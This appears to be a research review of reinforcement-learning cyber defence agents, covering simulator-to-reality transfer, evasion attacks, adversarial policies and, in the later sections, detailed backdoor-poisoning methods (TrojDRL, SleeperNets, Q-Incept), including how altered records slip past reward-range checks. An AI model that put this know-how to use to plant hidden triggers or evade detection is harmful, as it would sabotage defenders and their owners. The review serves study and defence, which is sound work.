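ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ nⱼ cᵢⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of steps on which the attacker disrupts server j, cᵢⱼ is the harm this does to goal i, and wᵢ is the weight of that goal. The goals are confidentiality, availability and integrity. Calculating ΔR for successive parts of an episode also shows whether the network recovers, which a single total hides. Somebody still has to choose the weights, though they are at least explicit. The formula leaves out disruption caused by the defender itself, so that needs a separate measure.

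### A changed network or an unfamiliar attacker

The plain CAGE Challenge 2 defender can't run on a network with one more host, because its neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. With 14 hosts, the observation would have 56 bits instead of 52, and there would be 156 actions instead of 145, so the developer would have to build and train a new neural network.

Graph neural networks avoid this. They represent machines as points and connections as lines, and update each machine's description with information from its neighbours. They apply the same weights to every machine, so they work for any number of machines. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) uses this method to train a single agent, then uses copies of it to defend several segments of a simulated network that differ in size and layout. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable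 Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also represents the agent's actions as changes to the graph, which makes its policy less sensitive to changes in the network. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) trains one agent on many layouts and against several attackers.

These designs are useful because retraining for every new laptop would be impractical. But a defender that can accept a new layout as input won't necessarily defend it well, unless its training taught it something that applies there. KEEP is a graph-based agent, yet Rice and colleagues found that its released training program used only one layout. On one random seed, they compared training on a single layout with training on fresh ones. Training on fresh layouts gave a better final score, −317 against −387, but training on the single layout had scored better at all four earlier checkpoints. One seed isn't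 enough to settle how much variety helps.

A graph design also doesn't prepare an agent for a different attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote a second attacker for CAGE Challenge 4 that has the same actions as the standard one but takes root access sooner, returns more often to machines it already controls, and spends more of its time doing damage there. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843, so each agent's loss was about six times as large. Some of the extra loss is unavoidable, because a more destructive attacker does more damage against any defender.

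Attackers that learn are also harder to stop than simple scripts. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), all the defenders had significantly lower returns against a previously unseen attacker trained by reinforcement learning. That attacker also reached the most goals on average of all those tested. The results also give a reason to compare trained defenders with simple ones. In a setting without false alarms, doing nothing scored −81,009, while a hand-written defender averaged −6,147 and a trained one −6,501. Both defenders had standard deviations above 5,000, so neither was clearly better.

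One response is to train the defender against better attackers. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) first trains an attacker to exploit newly added actions, then retrains the defender against it. The retrained defender did significantly better against the new attacker and remained robust against the old ones. This method works only after somebody has added the new technique to the simulator, so it helps defenders keep up with known attacks more than prepare for unknown ones.

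### From simulator to real machines

Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that defends a working network with a system that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small replicas of networks. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 25 specialists to divide the difference between simulator and reality into two gaps.

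The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its software, users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when developers turn that network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Running real software on virtual machines narrows the first gap but not the second. For example, a replica could run a company's actual database, but the agent's observations could still include a list of infected machines that no monitoring tool could reliably provide.

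Researchers have had some success in crossing both. In ARCD, the British research programme, engineers moved a defender from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a test system of virtual machines and physical hardware. According to Hicks and colleagues, this partly worked but took a great deal of engineering. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) also trains defenders in a simulator and tests them on a virtual network. Its agents need a program that translates events on the machines into the simulator's format and the agents' choices into commands. An error in that program could make a good policy fail.

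*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains its defender in a network of virtual machines instead of a separate simulator. The network has real software and vulnerabilities, and automated users. Interacting with this network is slow, so the agent learns its own model of it from the data it collects and practises mostly inside that model. The learned model avoids the errors of a hand-built simulator but can have its own. The test network also has no real users or attackers.

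#### A replica of an industrial network

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of moving from a simulator to running software. OT stands for operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. At KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Le and Stadler built a replica of a small plant from software containers, which isolate programs that share an operating system. Two controllers run two simulated water tanks, and two operator screens and an engineering workstation monitor and command the controllers. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to reach the tanks.

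To do so, the attacker must discover a supervisory machine, scan it, break in, inspect how it commands the controllers and then tamper with a tank. The defender can't see any of these steps. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the subnets, one for traffic between each supervisory machine and the office network, and one for traffic between each controller and the supervisory subnet. Ordinary work also produces packets, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean an attack.

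The defender has seven options. It can do nothing, reset one of the three supervisory machines, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset restarts the target and changes its address and login details, which locks the attacker out.

PPO needed five million steps of training. At 30 seconds a step, this would have taken nearly five years on the replica, so Le and Stadler trained the agents in a simulator, where training took about an hour. The simulator had to generate realistic packet counts, so they measured packet counts on the replica over 40,000 steps, or 14 days. Measuring how traffic depends on every combination of network state and defensive action would have required about 100 million steps, or roughly a century, so they assumed that traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing at that moment.

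They trained three agents. One saw only the latest six counts and another saw the last four sets. The third, BF-PPO, used a particle filter, which keeps 500 guesses about the hidden state of the network:

1. Each guess is a complete possible situation, including how far the attacker has got on every machine.
2. Every 30 seconds, the filter moves each guess forward using a model of the network and the attacker, along with the defender's own last action.
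3. It favours guesses that make the latest packet counts likely and drops those that don't.
4. The policy receives the share of guesses in each state. If 350 of the 500 have the workstation under attack from within, it receives 0.7 for that state.

Le and Stadler then tested the agents on the replica against three attackers. One went straight for the tanks, one explored first, and one avoided machines that the defender had recently reset. BF-PPO did best against all three, and nearly as well as an agent that could see the true state. In the simulator, it also beat a simple rule that used the same kind of probabilities. Agents that saw four sets of counts tended to do worse than agents that saw one, so more history didn't help without a good way to interpret it.

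BF-PPO did somewhat worse on the replica than in the simulator, as Le and Stadler had expected. Still, a policy that trained for an hour in a simplified model worked on running software with realistic traffic, which is more than most studies show. The simulator's packet counts came from the same replica, which favoured the policy, and a different plant would have different traffic. The test also ran only 20 episodes per attacker, so a failure that occurs in one episode in 20 would have a 36 per cent chance of never appearing.

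The larger limitation is that the best agent relies on a description of the adversary it is defending against, as Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* points out. If a real intruder behaves differently, the filter will adjust its estimates in the wrong direction, and the policy may act on estimates that are confident but wrong. Le and Stadler didn't test other attack types or network configurations. Help Net Security suggests that the probabilities could be useful without the learned policy, as a display showing staff how likely it is that an intruder has taken over each machine.

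#### Proposals for better training environments

Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a small, clearly stated problem and adding realism in stages, while checking each simplification against real software. They also want observations to come from tools that defenders actually have, as in Cyberwheel, a newer simulator that builds its observations from existing detection tools. Attackers should vary and adapt, and simulated users should produce enough ordinary traffic that an agent can't succeed by blocking everything.

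Time is harder to model. Hicks and colleagues advise against strict turns and ask for actions that overlap and vary in duration. R3ACE, a continuous-time simulator, has so far demonstrated this only on a very small problem. Adding realism can also create new faults, as in CAGE Challenge 4, where the problem with busy agents exists only because actions now take time.

For testing, they recommend training several times and measuring what happens on the network as well as the reward. These changes would address many of the pitfalls that McFadden and colleagues counted. Some of them, such as reporting more runs, don't require a new simulator.

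### What a wrong action costs

Defenders often act on machines that have no intruder. KEEP restores about 77 machines per episode, and Rice and colleagues found an intruder on only 45.6 per cent of them just before the restore finished. The other 42 or so were clean. KEEP still does much better than chance, because at any given time intruders are on only about 19 per cent of the machines it could restore. The simulator deducts one point for each mistake, whereas on a real network the harm would vary from machine to machine.

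Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, studied two of the best entries in CAGE Challenge 2. Both usually cleared an intruder within a step or two of a break-in. But about two-thirds of their restores were on machines where the intruder had only ordinary user access, and Claypoole and colleagues argue that Remove would have worked as well there without the penalty for restoring. This criticism is a little harsh, because Remove fails if the attacker gains root in the same step, so restoring can be a sensible precaution.

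The winning entry used Remove for about 56 per cent of its actions, but only about one Remove in 200 targeted a machine where it could evict an attacker. The simulator does not penalise Remove, so training did not discourage this. On a real machine, ending processes that look suspicious can stop legitimate work.

Le and Stadler's costs show how a designer's numbers determine the number of unnecessary interruptions. A tank under the attacker's control costs 10 points per step, and resetting its process costs 3. The simple rule in their comparison resets a process when the expected cost of leaving it alone is higher than the cost of the reset. If q is the probability that the attacker controls the tank, this means

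10q > 3, or q > 0.3

The rule would therefore reset a process that is 69 per cent likely to be healthy. If the penalty for a reset were 6 points instead, q would have to exceed 0.6. For a supervisory machine, the penalty is 2 points for a reset and only 1.5 per step for a known break-in, so the rule would not reset the machine until the intruder had probably gone further. A trained policy can act earlier because it accounts for what the intruder may do next, but it relies on the same penalties.

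Interrupting a process at the wrong moment could be dangerous, so the plant's operators may not see a reset as a small, fixed penalty. Le and Stadler's model doesn't yet include operational safety, but they plan to add it when they test the method with an industrial partner.

The danger is more immediate in vehicles. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues trained a group of agents to protect a simulated convoy in which an automated truck follows a human-driven one. They warn that a defender could block engine control messages while trying to stop an attack. An emergency brake signal is always unusual but isn't necessarily malicious, so a defender that blocks whatever looks abnormal could disable the brakes when the driver needs them. The driver is unlikely to know anything about cybersecurity and may be too busy to correct the mistake.

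Stopping an attack doesn't always undo its effects either. In one of their scenarios, an attacker sends false positions that lead the convoy off its route. The navigation system ignores any new position too far from its current estimate, so once the false positions have shifted that estimate, the system can reject the correct ones. The agents have to block the false messages and then reset the navigation system. If they only block the messages, the convoy may stay lost, and if they reset the system too early, the attacker can mislead it again.

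## What can an intruder do to an honestly trained defender?

In an evasion attack, an intruder can make a trained defender act wrongly by influencing what it observes, without touching its code, weights or training. The intruder may alter the observations themselves, or behave in ways that produce genuine observations to which the agent responds badly. An adversarial policy is an opponent that has learned to beat an agent through behaviour alone.

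### Small changes to an observation

Write o for the true observation, which is a list of numbers, and δ for the intruder's change to it. The usual way to limit such an attack is to bound the change to each number:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The agent receives o + δ instead of the true observation o, and the attack succeeds if the perturbation δ makes the agent choose a worse action. If the observation is an image and ε, the limit on the size of δ, is small, a person can't see the difference.

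A small change can flip an action because an image contains so many numbers. An agent playing an Atari game typically receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. For small changes, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, so changing number i by δᵢ shifts the preferred action's lead over its nearest rival by about wᵢδᵢ. An intruder who knows the weights can choose every sign so that each shift reduces the lead. The total reduction is then

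ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …)

If ε is 0.01 and every weight is 0.01 in size, this comes to about 2.8. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the lead by less than 0.02, because most of the shifts cancel. So an agent that copes well with noisy images can still be easy to fool.

The intruder may not need the defender's weights. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, describe how an attacker can train a replica from the target's observed behaviour and use it to design the input changes, since changes that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task. They also point out that an attacker who manipulates the sensors can make a provably safe driving policy crash. A shield has the same weakness if it relies on the false readings.

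A defender in CAGE Challenge 2 observes 52 bits. Bits can't change by small amounts, so the natural bound on an intruder's changes is the number of bits or hosts it can alter. A single bit separates a new exploit (1011) from an old one (0011), and a scan (1000) from no activity.

### Opponents that win by playing badly

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies in two-player games between simulated robots. An adversary could affect what its opponent saw only by moving its own body. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker fell over and lay on the ground, and the runner often fell too. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, so seeing the blocker was causing many of the falls.

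Wang and colleagues later did the same to KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their adversary beat it in more than 97 per cent of games, although amateurs could beat the adversary. They argue that good average performance doesn't imply good worst-case performance. Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, considers this point especially relevant to network defence.

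Later defences have only partly solved this problem. Gleave and colleagues found that retraining an agent against an adversary protects it from that adversary, but repeating the attack produces a new adversary that can beat it. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained adversaries still won most of their games against each.

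### Which observations can an intruder influence on a network?

Many published attacks on deep RL agents change the agent's observations directly. Meijer considers this unrealistic for network defence, because the defender's observations come from logs and traffic records that the intruder normally can't reach and whose integrity the owner could check. This assumption is fair for records on a separate, well-protected machine, but weaker for logs that a compromised machine produces itself, since an intruder with root access to that machine may be able to alter or stop them.

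Even without access to any logs, an intruder has some control over what they contain. They can set off an alert by scanning a machine, or avoid one by waiting. In Le and Stadler's replica of an industrial plant, where the defender sees only packet counts, an intruder could raise a count by sending traffic but couldn't easily lower it below the level that ordinary work produces, so it was easier to cause a false alarm than to make the network look quieter than it was. Kiely and colleagues found that defenders in CAGE Challenge 2 changed their strategy when the attacker's strategy changed, so an intruder can also expect to influence what the defender does next.

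An intruder can do harm just by causing false alarms. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that adversarial observations can lead automated defences to take unsafe actions and disrupt operations. Meijer saw something similar while training an attacker, which kept breaking into one host while the defender kept restoring it. Meijer compares this loop to a denial-of-service attack. A real intruder might be satisfied with that result, but Meijer wanted the attacker to reach the factory's operational server and changed its reward to break the loop.

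### Deceiving a defender in CAGE Challenge 2

For a master's project at the University of Edinburgh, Meijer trained a PPO defender for four million steps against the two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. The simulation included ordinary users, and the penalty for Restore was 5 points instead of 1, to discourage needless restores. Meijer then froze the defender and trained an attacker against it, also with PPO. The attacker could take only the usual attack actions and had no access to the defender's weights.

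Training the attacker directly against this defender didn't work, because it couldn't discover which sequences of actions were valid while the defender kept undoing them. Meijer therefore gave it 600,000 steps of practice against a defender that only watched, followed by two million against the real one. The table shows the results over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps:

| Attacker | Defender's average score | Episodes in which the attacker gained root on the operational server | Episodes in which the defender prevented disruption |
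|---|---|---|---|
| Meander | −27.5 | 0% | 100% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

When the defender stopped the trained attacker from disrupting the server, it mostly did so by restoring the server in the same step as the attempt. In 150-step episodes, its success rate fell to 49.4 per cent.

Sample episodes suggest how the attacker won. When it already held an enterprise server, it would regain root access on a machine in the user subnet. The defender tended to respond there, which gave the attacker another step to advance from the server. The attacker also learned to reach the operational server from any of the enterprise servers, whereas the scripted attackers always take the same route.

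It is less clear how much of this was deception. About 7 per cent of the attacker's actions were invalid, and Meijer found it hard to tell whether apparent diversions were deliberate or the result of incomplete learning. After practising against the passive defender, the attacker couldn't get out of the user subnet when it first faced the real defender. The later training was clearly essential, but Meijer thinks this was probably because the attacker had never encountered decoys before. Learning to cope with decoys would help it against many other defenders too.

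The result also comes from a single defender, which would have placed around twelfth in the original challenge. The higher penalty may have made this defender slower to restore machines. *The 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Cybersecurity* (Cyber Science Lab, 2025) included a paper by Meijer, Vyas, Mavroudis and Juarez on evasion against such agents in its September 2025 programme.

Two million steps amount to 20,000 attempted break-ins. No intruder could make that many attempts on a live network unnoticed, so the attack requires a copy of the defender and a reasonable simulation of the network. Meijer envisages a defender sold as a product, which an intruder could buy and practise against in private.

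### Attack programs written by a language model

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to attack several published defenders. One model reads a summary of earlier attacks and writes a plan, and another turns the plan into a program that controls the attacker for a whole episode. Training changes only the planner, which writes eight plans at a time, and makes plans that do better than the group's average more likely. The planner is a small open model from 2024, so the method doesn't depend on the strongest AI systems.

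Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner for each defender. These are the average scores of four defenders in CAGE Challenge 4, where zero is again the best:

| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Second version of H-MARL | MARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 |
| Attacker trained with PPO | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 |
| Same planner without training | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 |
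| Trident | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 |

Trident raised the defenders' losses by 628 per cent on average, compared with 36 per cent for the PPO attacker. In another simulator, CyberWheel, Trident cut the defender's reward from 4,575 to 36. The PPO attacker did slightly better there, reducing it to −66. One of Trident's programs for CyberWheel treated a machine as a decoy after repeated failures and stopped attacking it. Because the defender earns reward when decoys work, the 99 per cent fall in reward doesn't measure damage to the network alone.

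Masukawa and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of blind spots in the defenders. Rice and colleagues wrote their more destructive attacker by hand in Trident's format, with no search and no language model. It did almost as much damage to H-MARL Expert as Trident did. Against KEEP it did only a little more than half as much, though Trident faced a retrained version of KEEP. At least for H-MARL Expert, much of the loss may have come from facing an attacker that aims more directly at damage, rather than from a weakness that only a trained planner could find.

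Unfamiliar behaviour isn't enough to beat a defender either. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight hand-written attackers from the Trident project. KEEP scored between −99 and −166 against seven of them, better than its −187 against the standard script.

A better test of deception would be to train an attacker against one defender and then use it against others. If it did equally well against all of them, it would simply be a better attacker. If it did much worse, it must have been exploiting weaknesses particular to the first defender. Meijer leaves this test to future work.

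### How much do the defences guarantee?

Adversarial training exposes the defender to attackers that are learning to beat it. In one version, the double oracle method, each side keeps a collection of policies. The training program works out the best mixture of policies for each side, trains a new attacker against the defenders' mixture and a new defender against the attackers', adds both to the collections and repeats. This takes a lot of computation because every round trains new agents. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach.

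When neither side can improve by changing only its own mixture, the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. If one side's gain is also the other's loss, no attacker in the game can push the defender's expected return below a fixed value. This guarantee covers only actions that exist in the simulator, and it applies to the average return, so individual episodes can still go badly. It also holds only if training has reached the equilibrium, which is hard to confirm.

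Exploitability measures how far a defender is from that point, as the attacker's gain from replacing its current strategy with the best one it can find against this defender. Miles's *AI vs. AI* reports that a method developed by BAE Systems reduced exploitability in CAGE Challenge 2 from 39.52 to −12.50. In the simulator PrimAITE, exploitability fell by 81 per cent, from 0.01938 to 0.0036.

True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current strategy. The negative figure, which Miles describes as "red unable to win", therefore means only that the search found no attack better than those already in use. The search used PPO, which also produced the much weaker of the two attackers trained against KEEP and H-MARL Expert, so a defender that withstands one kind of trained attacker may still lose to another.

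Certified robustness gives a proof instead of a measurement, but only about altered observations. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the observation many times and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and that action has probability p, no change smaller than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the choice. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. With σ at 0.1 and p at 0.99, r is about 0.23. Spread evenly over the 28,224 numbers in the Atari example, that allows a change of about 0.0014 to each, or roughly a third of one brightness level on a screen with 256. If every decision in an episode meets its bound, the attack can't change the outcome. One decision that falls short can lead the agent somewhere new.

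For the plain CAGE Challenge 2 defender, a computer could check every false observation an intruder could create. If the intruder can falsify the codes of at most two hosts, each observation has 52 alternatives with one code changed and 1,248 with two, so 1,300 checks would show whether any of them changes the defender's action. Often one would, and it should, because a defender that restores a server in response to an alert on that server has to act differently when the alert disappears. Such a defender can't be robust to an intruder who can erase the alert, so protecting the logs would help more here than a certificate of robustness.

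Bounding δ does not help against an attacker like Meijer's, because every observation the attacker causes is genuine. For now, the main protection is adversarial training, but there is no proof that this training has covered the attack that matters.

### Finding a weakness or planting one

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) distinguished run-time from training-time attacks on network-defence agents, and its own attack was on training. In a run-time attack, also called an evasion attack, the intruder must find a weakness that already exists in the trained policy. The owner may remove that weakness by retraining, even by accident.

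An attacker who plants a backdoor changes the policy in advance and can choose both the trigger and the target action. According to Vyas, the planted behaviour stays dormant until the trigger appears, and the agent still performs well on ordinary observations. The intruder then doesn't need to practise against the defender and only needs a way to make the trigger appear in the defender's observations.

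## How is a backdoor trained into an agent?

An attacker plants a backdoor by altering a small share of the records a policy learns from. The altered records contain the trigger and make the target action look like the best choice whenever the trigger is present. The attacker leaves the other records alone, so the agent still learns its ordinary job. Researchers have found several ways to do this since 2019, which differ mainly in how they make the target action look like the best choice.

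### The attacker's two aims

A backdoored policy has to take the target action when the trigger appears, and otherwise earn about the same return as an honestly trained policy. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, write these two aims as formulas. Let s be an ordinary state and s̃ the same state with the trigger added. (For a defender that can't see the state, read s as the observation.) The attacker wants to make this average as large as possible:

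(1/|S|) Σ π⁺(a⁺ | s̃)

S is the set of ordinary states, |S| is the number of states in it, and Σ adds up one term for each state. π⁺ is the backdoored policy, a⁺ is the target action, and π⁺(a⁺ | s̃) is the probability that the policy takes that action when the trigger is present, so a value of 1 means that the trigger always works.

The attacker also wants to make a second average as small as possible:

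(1/|S|) Σ | V(s, π⁺) − V(s, π) |

Here π is a policy that the same algorithm learned from honest records. V(s, π) is the expected return of π from state s onwards in the original task, where the trigger never appears, and V(s, π⁺) is the same for the backdoored policy. The vertical bars give the absolute value of the difference. If the average is zero, the two policies do equally well from every starting point, so the owner can't detect the backdoor from ordinary scores.

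Experiments use simpler measures. The attack success rate is how often the agent takes the target action when researchers add the trigger to its observations. The clean return is the total reward the agent receives without the trigger.

*TrojDRL*, by Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, adds the condition that the trigger should have little effect on a policy trained without tampering. If a pattern already makes such policies fail, an attacker who uses it is exploiting an existing weakness, as in an evasion attack, and didn't need to tamper with the training.

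Neither formula measures harm, which can depend on the state in which the agent takes the target action. For a network defender, doing nothing is correct on a quiet network but may be the worst choice during an intrusion. Inaction is also hard to recognise as sabotage, because every defender does nothing some of the time.

### TrojDRL: false rewards

TrojDRL was one of the first attacks of this kind. On each altered step, the attacker adds a small grey square to the corner of an Atari game's screen, then sets the reward to +1, the top of the normal range, if the agent takes the target action, and to −1 for any other action.

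The false penalties were as important as the false rewards. In a test on the game Breakout, the attack failed when it used only the +1 rewards. The algorithm under attack, A3C, is an actor-critic method like PPO, so it makes an action more probable when its advantage is positive. Leaving later rewards aside, if every altered step earned +1, the critic would learn to predict +1 whenever the square appeared, and the advantage of the target action would be 1 − 1 = 0. But if other actions earn −1 and the agent takes the target action half the time, the critic predicts 0. The advantage is then +1 for the target action and −1 for the others.

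Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 of 80 million training steps, a poisoning rate of 0.025 per cent. Across five games, the agents took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the square was present. The attack worked even when the attacker could change only the observations and rewards during training, not the agent's actions.

The timing of the changes also mattered. On Breakout, 20,000 alterations spread evenly over training were enough, but the same number failed when they all came at the beginning, middle or end. Altering a million steps failed too. Poisoning beyond about 1 per cent can damage the agent's ordinary play, so more isn't always better for the attacker. An attacker with access to the training for only a short time might therefore fail with this method.

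### BackdooRL: an opponent's moves as the trigger

To set off TrojDRL's backdoor, an attacker has to edit the agent's observations. An intruder on a network usually can't do that, but can influence what the defender observes through its own behaviour. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) showed in *BACKDOORL* that an opponent's behaviour can serve as a trigger. They used four two-player contests between simulated robots, similar to the games in which Gleave and colleagues had trained adversarial policies. The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a short time.

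In this attack, the attacker supplies the finished policy and so controls all of its training. Wang and colleagues trained one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible. They then trained a new network to imitate both, playing to win in ordinary games and to lose once the opponent had given the signal. This network has a memory, so it can keep losing after the opponent starts to move again. Because the memory fades, the losing policy had to be quick. It lost in 12 to 51 per cent fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

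The signal reduced the agent's win rate by 17 to 37 per cent, depending on the game. This effect is much weaker than TrojDRL's, but an opponent can produce the trigger without access to the agent's sensors. On a network, the equivalent would be a pattern of activity that an intruder can cause. However, a plain CAGE Challenge 2 defender has almost no memory, so it would respond only while that pattern was visible in its observation.

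### SleeperNets: cancelling the future

Fixed false rewards worked well on Atari games, but Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that they can't work on every task. They gave two small examples. In one, the false reward doesn't outweigh the target action's bad long-term consequences. In the other, the agent collects more false rewards on a slow route to the finish than on a fast one, because the slow route passes through more altered steps. The agent then learns to take the slow route even when there is no trigger, which lowers its clean return.

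SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting each false reward to what the agent can expect afterwards. When the trigger is present and action a leads to the next state s′, the false reward is

1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it didn't. V(s′) is the return the agent can expect from the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The total value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

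1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′) + γV(s′) = 1[a = a⁺]

The false rewards cancel out the value of whatever follows an action, so the target action is always worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. A matching correction to the reward one step earlier keeps the false rewards from changing the value of ordinary states.

Suppose a network defender can expect a return of −10 after restoring a server and −200 after doing nothing, and γ is 0.99. If the target action is doing nothing, the false reward is 1 + 0.99 × 200 = 199 for doing nothing and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 for restoring the server. Once the discounted later losses are included, doing nothing is worth 1 and restoring is worth 0, so the agent learns to do nothing when the trigger appears.

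The attacker makes these changes after an episode has finished, when they can estimate V from the rewards that followed. Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on six simulated tasks: two Atari games, car racing, merging onto a motorway, steering a robot car around hazards, and trading bitcoin. Over three training runs per task, the success rate was 100 per cent on all six, and the average return without the trigger was at least 96.5 per cent of that of an agent trained without the attack. A version of TrojDRL that did not change the agent's actions had a success rate of 99.8 per cent on the Atari game Breakout, but only 57.2 per cent on the motorway task.

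SleeperNets also needed to alter very few steps, because the attacker could stop poisoning whenever the success rate reached 100 per cent. On Breakout, the final poisoning rate was about 0.001 per cent. Its main weakness, as Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge, is that the false rewards can become arbitrarily large. CAGE Challenge 2 never gives a reward above zero, so a reward of 199 would be easy to spot.

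### Why normal reward limits defeat these attacks

Any reward outside the range that a task can produce must be false, so a developer who knows the range can check for such rewards without raising false alarms. On the Atari game Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values from −5 to +6. Many training programs also clip or rescale rewards to a narrow range to make learning more stable, and this can remove most of a false reward.

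Rathbun and colleagues use a very small task to show why this defeats the earlier methods. The agent makes one decision. If it takes the ordinary action, it earns 1 on every later step for ever. If it takes the target action, the episode ends at once and it earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ, the ordinary action has a return of

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

which is 99 when γ is 0.99. To make the target action better when the trigger is present, TrojDRL would need false rewards larger than 49.5 in size, positive for the target action and negative for the other. SleeperNets would set the reward for the ordinary action to −99.

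Now suppose the attacker must keep every reward between 0 and 1. At most, the attacker can set the first-step reward to 1 for the target action and 0 for the ordinary action. The agent would still choose the ordinary action, because 1 is much less than 99. The attack would work only if γ were below one half, far lower than the values developers normally use.

A stronger form of TrojDRL forces the agent to take the target action more often during training, but this doesn't help. The agent gets more experience of the action, but what happens next doesn't change, so the agent still learns that the episode ends.

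### Q-Incept: false records of what the agent did

Q-Incept, the attack in the 2025 paper, also changes the record of which action the agent took. Suppose the agent takes the ordinary action and then earns a reward of 1 on every step. The attacker changes the stored record to show that the trigger was present and that the agent took the target action, so the rewards appear to result from the target action.

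The table gives the value of each action in the small task when the trigger is present and γ is 0.99:

| What the attacker changes | Target action | Ordinary action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 99 |
| Rewards, kept between 0 and 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Rewards within the same limits, and the recorded action | 100 | 99 |

All the rewards in the last row are within the normal range, so neither clipping nor a range check would stop the attack. The agent never took the target action on that step, so nothing unusual happened in the simulator. The only evidence is that the recorded action differs from the one the simulator carried out. A developer could find this by comparing the two, but only with a separate log that the attacker hadn't changed.

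Rathbun and colleagues proved two results about an ideal version of this attack. The target action is always the best choice when the trigger is present, and a policy that is best for the altered task is also best for the original one when the trigger is absent. Both results assume that the trigger never occurs in ordinary observations, and the ideal attacker knows the best action in every state. The results also apply to the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. For example, the proofs hold for very low poisoning rates, but in practice the attack stops working well when there are too few altered records to learn from.

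A real attacker has to estimate which steps turned out well. Q-Incept learns these estimates while the agent trains, which slows training. On one machine, training on Q*bert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets. Rathbun and colleagues concede that an owner might notice the extra computation.

### Results on seven tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept on seven simulated tasks and compared it with TrojDRL and SleeperNets, limiting all three attacks to rewards within the range that the agent had ordinarily received. The victims were PPO agents, and each result is an average over five training runs with different seeds. The table gives the success rates on four of the tasks, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign:

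| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | 1% | 93.2% ± 15.1 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 5.6% ± 7.7 |
| Highway Merge (joining a motorway) | 10% | 61.6% ± 23.3 | 1.5% ± 0.5 | 1.2% ± 0.7 |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% ± 0 | 55.6% ± 39.4 | 22.5% ± 20.8 |
| Safety Car (avoiding hazards) | 0.1% | 100% ± 0 | 84.0% ± 29.1 | 53.4% ± 9.5 |

The other three tasks were the Atari games Frogger, Pacman and Breakout, with a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent. Q-Incept's average success was below 90 per cent on only one of the seven tasks, Highway Merge. SleeperNets had succeeded every time on Highway Merge when its rewards were unlimited, but almost never did within the limits.

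Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Highway Merge was difficult to attack because a crash carries a high penalty and training lasted only 100,000 steps, which gave the attacker little time to learn which actions were good. They tested the second explanation by giving the attacker estimates from an earlier, complete training run, and the attack's success rate rose from 61.6 to 93.4 per cent. Poor estimates were therefore the attacker's main weakness, and an attacker who knows the task well in advance could do better than in the main experiments.

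Q-Incept was meant to leave the clean return unchanged, but it didn't always do so. On Safety Car, its victims earned only about 80 per cent of an honest agent's return. The figures for the two other attacks were similar, at 81 and 86 per cent. A developer who had trained honest agents on the same task might notice such a loss. On the other three tasks in the table, the clean return under Q-Incept was at least 98 per cent of an honest agent's.

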